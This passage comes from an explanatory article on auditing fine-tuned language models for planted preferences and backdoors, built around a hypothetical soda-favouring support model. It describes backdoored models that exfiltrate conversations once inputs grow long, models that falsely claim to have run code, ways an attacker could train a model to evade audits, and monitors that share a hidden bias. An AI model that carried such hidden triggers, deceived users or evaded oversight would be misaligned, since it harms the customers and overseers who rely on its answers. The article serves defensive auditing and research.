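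Larger adapters hardly helped. Talaei and colleagues trained LoRA adapters of nine ranks, from 1 to 256, to imitate the Fanta model, and Petri's detection rate stayed between 33% and 47%. Training a full copy of the base model also barely changed the detection rate. The comparison seems fair to these alternatives, because the researchers chose the settings that made each one mention the favoured thing most often on unrelated topics.

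The LoRA adapters learned the preference. Fanta appeared in 74% of the rank-64 adapter's answers about favourites, close to the cartridge's 80%, but Petri identified the preference in only 43% of the adapter's sessions. The cartridge's advantage therefore seems to be that its preference also appears when Petri's prompt is vague, such as "Name something you like."

Talaei and colleagues repeated the experiment with other instructions for the teacher and with another base model. The three Llama owl models in the table come from different insertions, so their rates aren't measurements of the same model.

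| Suspected model | Petri without the cartridge | Petri with the cartridge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Fanta, named in the teacher's instruction | 33% | 100% |
| Llama, owl, named in the instruction | 37% | 70% |
| Llama, Fanta, described but not named | 30% | 100% |
| Llama, owl, described but not named | 20% | 100% |
| Llama, owl, described at length (272 tokens) | 27% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B, Fanta | 8% | 47% |
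| Qwen3-4B, owl | 12% | 40% |

Detection on Qwen3 was much better than before but still failed in more than half of the sessions. On the Qwen3 owl model, detection with a full copy of the base model succeeded in 23% of sessions, and the cartridge succeeded in only five more sessions out of 30. The difference was much larger for Fanta, where the cartridge succeeded in 47% of sessions and the full copy in 3%.

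A contractor would usually also train a model to do something useful. To imitate this, the researchers took a Llama owl model that named owls in 94% of its answers about favourites and trained it further on school mathematics problems. Its accuracy on these rose from 68.5% to 78.5%, and its preference rate fell only to 92%. With a cartridge, Petri detected the preference in 28 of 30 sessions (93%), compared with about 27% for the LoRA adapter and the full copy. The baseline for the 93% is the 100% rate of this model's cartridge version before the mathematics training, not the 70% in the main test.

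This shows that a preference can survive later training and remain detectable. But that training was mild, with 100 steps and a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. The soda model's contractor used 20,000 support conversations, which probably changed the model much more.

### Problems with the explanation

The owl preference is concentrated in a few components. When Talaei and colleagues decomposed the change in one model's probabilities, the first eight components held 86% of the signal on owl-related tokens but only 51% of the total variance. In the owl model whose teacher's instruction never used the word "owl", the figures were 80% and 42%. But these models had received no further training except to insert the preference, so the strongest components had little else to contain.

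These figures also don't show amplification. In the theory, amplification means a concentration ratio above 1. The measured ratio at eight components is 0.86, so keeping only those components would make the owl signal slightly weaker. The measurement supports the assumption that the preference is concentrated, but not the claim that dropping the residual exposes it.

It is also unclear why the residual would hide the preference in these models. The researchers saved the Fanta model early in training, and they say that leakage is low at that stage because the change in probabilities is still too small to affect unrelated topics, and that it rises later. By that account, the preference rarely shows up in those contexts because it is still weak there, not because something suppresses it. Their own theory predicts little amplification when the preference is weak. A better test would use a model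 whose trainer had deliberately taught it to hide the preference, as Lamerton and Roger did with their refusal examples.

Size alone doesn't explain why the cartridge worked and the LoRA adapters didn't. For this Llama model, a 16-token cartridge has about 0.9 million trainable parameters, and a rank-1 LoRA adapter has between about 0.3 and 1.5 million, depending on which matrices it covers. Yet Petri identified Fanta in 100% of sessions with the cartridge and 37% with the rank-1 adapter.

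### A cartridge resembles the instruction that inserted the preference

The form of the cartridge may matter more than its size. The Fanta model learned its preference by imitating a teacher, which was the base model with an instruction in front of the prompt. Inside a model, both an instruction and a cartridge are a series of keys and values. Talaei and colleagues prove that if the suspected model matches its teacher exactly, a cartridge at least as long as the instruction can reproduce the suspected model perfectly by containing the instruction's keys and values. They know of no equally simple solution for a LoRA adapter.

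The cartridge may therefore have worked so well because it reconstructed the original instruction. This would explain why the Llama cartridge named Fanta in 80% of its answers about favourites, while the model it imitated did so in 50%. It might also explain why 16 tokens was the best size, since the Fanta instruction is about a dozen tokens long. The Qwen3 results fit this explanation less well, because the Qwen3 cartridge named Fanta less often than the model it imitated (72% against 82%).

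The researchers respond to these objections with the test that used a 272-token description. A 16-token cartridge is far too short to contain that instruction, yet it still raised detection to 97%. They conclude that the cartridge recovers the preference rather than its wording. This answers the objection about length but not the one about form, because the long description was also an instruction placed before the prompt. The mathematics training is a somewhat better response because no instruction caused the changes it made to the weights.

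Talaei and colleagues concede that the method may work less well on preferences inserted in other ways, such as through poisoned data, backdoors or direct edits to the weights, which may spread a preference over many patterns. They chose their method of insertion because it resembles ordinary fine-tuning and leaves nothing suspicious in the training text. But a contractor who trains a model on conversations that recommend a soda uses a different method, and nobody has reported whether a cartridge would reveal the resulting preference.

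The 56 AuditBench models that Sheshadri and colleagues published would suit such a test. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* used them to test two related methods. The first keeps only the strongest direction of each weight difference, a limit on capacity much like the cartridge's. It helped substantially with the models trained on documents but hardly at all with those trained on conversations. The second amplifies score differences while generating text, much as Aranguri and McGrath do. It performed similarly overall, and it also worked when a reference model with an instruction to be safe replaced the base model. The first method's weak result on models trained on conversations is a reason to be cautious about the soda model.

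### What the auditors knew, and what a clean model would show

Petri's instructions mentioned a planted preference and suggested drinks and animals among the subjects to try, although Talaei and colleagues state that neither auditor received a nearby category. They also argue, correctly, that the instructions can't explain the improvement because the auditors had the same ones before and after amplification. But the 100% result is probably too optimistic for a company that doesn't know whether there is a preference. AuditBench's investigator, whose prompt mentioned only a possible hidden behaviour, reached 67%.

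The method has also been tested only on a favourite animal and a favourite soda, where a successful audit just has to produce the right word. The researchers leave political framing and demographic stereotypes to future work, because these may involve many patterns at once. They also accept that the method may miss a very weak preference, but consider such a preference unlikely to affect what the model does, which is a less reasonable assumption for hiring than for sodas.

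The most important missing figure for a buyer is the false-alarm rate, because Talaei and colleagues report no test of cartridges on harmless fine-tuned models. They tracked Petri's detection rate from the start of the training that inserted the preferences, when the models were almost the same as the base, but those audits used no cartridge and counted only reports of the preference that the researchers were planting. A cartridge trained on an honest customer-service model would also amplify something, perhaps a habit of apologising or offering vouchers. Petri had already reported a preference for nuclear energy that nobody had planted.

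The food-delivery company could estimate the false-alarm rate itself by fine-tuning its verified base on its own past conversations several times, training a cartridge for each version and auditing them all. If none of ten clean versions led to a report of a favoured brand, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, but the company would have a rough upper limit.

An attacker who knows that the cartridge learns from differences between the suspected model and its base on ordinary prompts can train the model to reduce them. Lamerton and Roger's training penalised those differences. If the two models matched perfectly on all 5,000 prompts, an ideal cartridge would learn to do nothing. Training can't usually achieve a perfect match, and the theory predicts more amplification when a strong preference is well suppressed, so the outcome is hard to guess. The company can make such a penalty less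 useful by training the cartridge on its own customers' messages, including those about drinks, because the contractor can't match the base model's responses to those without giving up the preference. Talaei and colleagues expect the choice of prompts to matter but haven't explored it.

The method is listed for the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. No independent replication seems to have appeared so far.

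### Testing how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, also found that an intermediate capacity works best, and they did compare their models with clean ones. Their method trains the suspected model itself, on open examples of a behaviour that the examiner suspects, while updating only a small random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour hidden somewhere should learn to show it more easily than one that doesn't. They measure this as

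$$R=\frac{\text{score after training a share } p \text{ of the parameters}}{\text{score after training all of them}}$$

With too few parameters, neither kind of model learns anything. With all of them, both learn the behaviour and the difference disappears.

The team trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten ways of provoking the models through prompts failed to distinguish them from clean versions. Training with 5% of the parameters distinguished all five. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base, although the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviours.

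One test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B involved a behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted. Earlier researchers had found prompts that made this model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

The best share of parameters varied, from 3–10% in most of the first tests to 10–20% for the AuditBench models, so an examiner has to try several and compare each with a control. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. The method requires the examiner to know which behaviour to look for, though not what triggers it, so the food-delivery company couldn't start with it. But if an amplified model kept mentioning orange soda, the company could train both the suspected model and the base on a few hundred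 enthusiastic recommendations of that soda. It could then repeat this with a rival brand and see whether the suspected model had a head start over the base with only one of them.

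## Deciding what a finding or a clean result means

An investigator agent that names orange soda may be right, but it may also be wrong, as Petri was when it reported a bias towards nuclear energy in about 25% of Talaei and colleagues' sessions. In about 60% of those sessions it reported nothing else. A company that rejected a model after any positive session would reject almost every model it audited this way. If the sessions are independent, the probability that at least one of 30 reports the nuclear bias is

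$$1-0.75^{30}\approx 0.9998$$

Counting the reports helps only a little and can't by itself show which preference someone planted. Petri reported the real owl preference in 11 of 30 sessions before any amplification. At a rate of 25%, the nuclear bias would appear in 7 or 8 of 30 sessions on average, but it would appear in 11 or more about one time in ten.

The sessions were also less independent than the calculation assumes. Talaei and colleagues ran five sets of instructions six times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the auditor and the judge. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs with the same instructions, $n$ sessions in groups of $m$ carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

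$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, an invented value, the 30 sessions provide as much information as 12 independent ones. A quirk of Haiku itself could affect every session, so repeating the audit would not average it out.

### Choosing the rule before the audit

The food-delivery company first needs to know what the agent reports when there is nothing to find. It should run the same audit on the base model and on several clean versions fine-tuned on its own past conversations. It needs the fine-tuned versions because harmless training can also shift preferences. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports unexpected shifts after fine-tuning with no planted preference, and links their size to how likely the model was to show the trait beforehand. If the base model already names a particular soda 8% of the time, fine-tuning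 could raise that rate without anyone intending it.

Next, the company writes down its decision rule before it audits the suspected model. For each model, it counts the sessions, out of 30, in which the model names each thing, subtracts the base model's count and keeps the largest rise. It will investigate the suspected model only if that model's largest rise is at least 8 sessions and exceeds the largest rise in every clean version. With nine clean versions, a suspected model that is also clean and was trained similarly has at most a 10% chance of showing the largest rise of the ten. With 19 clean versions, the chance is at most 5%.

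A person should read the transcripts behind any high count. Lamerton and Roger compared their automated judge's labels with a person's on 50 conversations, and all five disagreements were false alarms by the judge.

The company noticed the soda only because its count was high, so the sessions that produced that count can't also confirm the preference. To confirm it, the company needs to ask the suspected model, the base model and the clean versions new questions about drinks. It also needs a second kind of evidence that would go wrong for different reasons, such as a count of brands in the training conversations. Having a second agent chat with the model is a weaker check, particularly if that agent runs on the same language model as the first.

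### How far one result should move the estimate

Even a good test leaves a lot of doubt when hidden preferences are rare. Suppose that 1% of delivered models have one, that an audit detects 70% of those, and that it raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model with a positive result has a hidden preference:

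$$P(\text{preference}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{0.01\times0.70}{0.01\times0.70+0.99\times0.05}\approx 0.12$$

Of 10,000 models, 100 have a hidden preference and the audit flags 70 of them, but it also flags 495 clean ones. After a negative result, the probability is

$$P(\text{preference}\mid\text{negative})=\frac{0.01\times0.30}{0.01\times0.30+0.99\times0.95}\approx 0.003$$

Suppose the company audits the 565 flagged models again. If the two audits' errors are independent, the second flags 49 of the 70 biased models and about 25 of the 495 clean ones, so a model flagged twice has about a 66% chance of having a hidden preference. But if the same agent asks similar questions, it will tend to repeat its mistakes. If it flags, say, 90% of the biased models and 60% of the clean ones again, then 63 biased models and 297 clean ones are flagged twice, and the second flag raises the probability only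 to 17.5%.

A second clean result lowers the probability of a hidden preference from 0.3% to 0.1% if the two audits' errors are independent. But if the first audit missed the preference because none of its questions concerned drinks, repeating those questions will miss it too, and the probability stays at about 0.3%.

The starting estimate matters as much as the test. If the company starts at 20% because the contractor has refused to hand over its training data, one positive result raises the probability to 78%. The company should not then count the refusal again as separate evidence.

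### What a clean result covers

The 0.3% also depends on the audit having a 70% chance of detecting whatever preference the model has. If the preference is subtle and the audit has only a 10% chance of detecting it, a negative result lowers the probability that the model has it from 1% to about 0.95%, which is hardly worth the cost of the audit.

Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes an extreme case. Five open-weight models added a harmless marker line to every fix they wrote for the Linux kernel and to none of their fixes for other code. A buyer who tested only other projects could have kept getting clean results no matter how many tests they ran. This is one vendor's demonstration, but the method requires only a single adapter and about $30 of computing.

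Whether a model misbehaves can depend on the length of a conversation as well as its subject. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave once the input was long enough. In one simulation, a model tried to email the conversation to an outsider in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and in 75% of trials above 700. Single short questions suit Petri's search for preferences, but an audit made of them would almost never reach that length.

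A company that reports a clean result should list the topics, languages and conversation lengths it tested, and state the smallest preference it could have detected. Fifty answers from each model on one topic chosen in advance give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 30% in the share of answers showing the preference. The same test would usually miss a rise from 8% to 15%.

### Choosing a response

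Whether a 12% probability is enough to reject a model depends on the costs. If rejecting a clean model costs $C$ and accepting a biased one costs $L$, rejection is cheaper on average when the probability is above

$$\frac{C}{C+L}$$

If replacing the soda model would cost $20,000 and a hidden soda preference would cost the company $5,000 in lost trust, the company should reject the model only when the probability of a hidden preference is above 80%. Below that, more testing makes sense. For a hiring model that costs the same to replace but could cause $500,000 of harm, the threshold is about 4%, so a single positive audit would be enough to reject it.

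If the company rejects the model, it can return to the last version it trusts. When the adapter is separate, the company can do this by removing it and running the verified base. In Mada's tests, the clean base never produced the marker line, so the behaviour came entirely from the adapter. The base will be worse at customer support, and returning to it won't remove a preference that was there before the contractor started.

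The company can then fine-tune the base itself, but it shouldn't train on anything the suspected model wrote, including its answers to customers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained a student model on text paraphrased by a model that had a favourite animal. The student's preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points. Preferences transferred even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so deleting every favourable mention of the soda would not make the old answers safe to reuse.

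Restricting what the model can do is cheaper. The company could answer questions about drinks from a fixed menu and require the customer to confirm every item before the model adds it to an order. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* also recommends that a human confirm actions that a compromised model could trigger. These restrictions work for a preference the company has found, but the model may have others.

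Comparing models from different suppliers can reveal a preference that only one model has. If two models give the same answers about refunds but name different drinks, the company knows to investigate the drink answers. Agreement is less informative, since both models may have picked up the same preference from a shared base model or from conversations bought from the same firm.

While a model is in service, the company can send a random 1% of customers' messages to the base model as well and compare the names in the two sets of answers each week. This covers subjects nobody thought to test, but customers will have received some biased answers before the difference becomes clear.

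### Trying to train the behaviour out

Removing the preference while keeping the model would avoid most of these costs. Almost all the evidence on removal comes from backdoors, and the early results were discouraging. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors can persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour, sometimes made models better at recognising their triggers, which hid the behaviour.

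Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data is also unreliable. Wen and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that reveals its system prompt, then fine-tuned it to classify news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one that started without the backdoor, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. The preference for owls that Talaei and colleagues planted also survived mathematics training almost intact.

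*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compared five removal methods on six backdoors in each of two small models. The table shows how often, on average, the backdoors still worked afterwards.

| Method | Must the defender know the trigger? | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | No | 69% | 65% |
| BD-VAX, which suppresses suspicious components and then fine-tunes | No | 38% | 28% |
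| CROW | No | 5% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning on normal answers to prompts with the trigger | Yes | 29% | 30% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 2% | 5% |

Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the backdoor. The results for clean fine-tuning had a standard deviation of more than 40 points, and a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests still worked nearly every time after most methods were applied. CROW had a good result on Gemma, but it lowered the model's benchmark performance by about 15% and raised its rate of harmful answers by 20 points.

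NEEDLE edits the weights without further training. In each layer it edits, it subtracts the average activations for ordinary prompts from those for prompts with the trigger, which gives a direction $b$. It then changes each output matrix $W$ so that the matrix can no longer write anything along $b$:

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

Here $u$ is the part of $b$ that lies outside four directions linked to refusing harmful requests. Without excluding those directions, one edited model gave harmful answers 14 points more often, compared with 6 points more often under the full method.

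The soda preference doesn't fit this recipe because its trigger is the subject of drinks. $b$ would contain much of what distinguishes drinks questions from others, so removing it could damage the model's ability to answer them. NEEDLE is designed to make the model respond as if the trigger were absent, but the company wants normal answers about drinks.

Other researchers have tried to remove backdoors whose triggers they don't know. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and trained each model to ignore one trigger, which often weakened others too. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. The same amount of training on clean text alone had no effect. Backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, such as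 "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a method based on this effect, in which the defender plants a backdoor and then removes it, hoping to remove an unknown one too. The company could try the same with a planted preference for a brand of crisps, but these experiments concern triggers, and a preference for one brand may share little with a preference for another.

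Some methods have small enough drawbacks to use as a precaution. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) proposes this use for models that read images as well as text. A similar method in *Plato's Form* (2026) lowered a clean model's accuracy at recognising emotions from 91.0% to 89.4%. When attackers knew about this defence but not the exact pattern it looks for, their backdoors still worked about 9–11% of the time.

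The rest of the system may need cleaning too. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a backdoor in a retriever, the component that finds documents for a model to read. On one set of questions, the trigger lowered the score for correct answers by 28 points before clean fine-tuning and about 30 points after. The soda model doesn't search for documents, but a later version might.

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands without seeing the germs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, and an attacker has corrupted its answer to 37 + 25. The user picks a random number, such as 50, and asks the program for 37 + 50, which is 87, and 25 − 50, which wraps round to 75. The user then asks for 87 + 75 and gets 62, the right answer, without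 asking the corrupted question. The program might also get some of these other sums wrong, so the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common result.

The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers lie close to certain mathematical functions, such as linear ones or polynomials. Nobody knows how to rebuild a drink recommendation from a model's answers to random other questions. The soda preference also affects nearly every question about drinks, so there would be few uncorrupted answers to work from.

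### When the monitor has the same source

When a company uses one language model to monitor another's answers, the monitor can have the same hidden preference. The contractor might supply both models, or the company might build the monitor from the suspected model because it already handles support conversations. A monitor that also prefers the orange soda may not flag a recommendation for it.

Plain software that counts brand names has no preferences to inherit. For judgments that need a language model, the company should choose a monitor from a different developer and test it with swapped names. The company could take 100 answers that push the orange soda, make copies that push a lemon soda instead, and give the monitor both sets. If the monitor flags 80 of the lemon answers and 30 of the orange ones, the company shouldn't rely on it. A monitor that flags neither set treats the brands equally,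 but it is no use either.

### The record for the soda model

The company's record might look like this, with invented results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Origin | The base matches the developer's hash, and the chat template is unchanged |
| Rule, written before the audit | Investigate if the largest rise over the base is at least 8 of 30 sessions and exceeds that of all nine clean versions |
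| Suspected model | Petri names the orange soda in 12 sessions, against none for the base |
| Clean versions | Largest rise of 4 sessions, for delivery vouchers |
| Fresh questions about drinks | Soda in 41 of 50 answers; base, 4; clean versions, 2 to 7 |
| Questions on other subjects | Soda in 1 of 60 answers; base, 0 |
| Swapped names | 52 pairs favour the orange soda and 8 the lemon; base, 18 and 16 |
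| Training conversations | Soda in 900 of 20,000; in the company's own past conversations, 12 of 20,000 |
| New adapter trained on the same files | Soda in 40 of 50 answers about drinks |
| Disclosure | The contractor declared no payments connected with recommendations |

The company rejects the model because it has a strong, undisclosed preference for one soda, and the contractor's training files are enough to produce that preference. The results don't show who wrote the 900 conversations or whether anyone paid for them, so the company asks the contractor to name the supplier. Meanwhile, it removes the adapter, runs the verified base model and keeps the suspected model's answers out of future training data. Any replacement has to pass the same tests.

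If the suspected model had named the soda in 5 of the 50 answers and the other checks had found nothing, the company could have accepted it for customer support. The company would then record the topics and conversation lengths it tested, and that its tests could have missed a rise from 8% to 15%. The acceptance would apply only to the tested files with the same system prompt, and a change to either would require a new audit.
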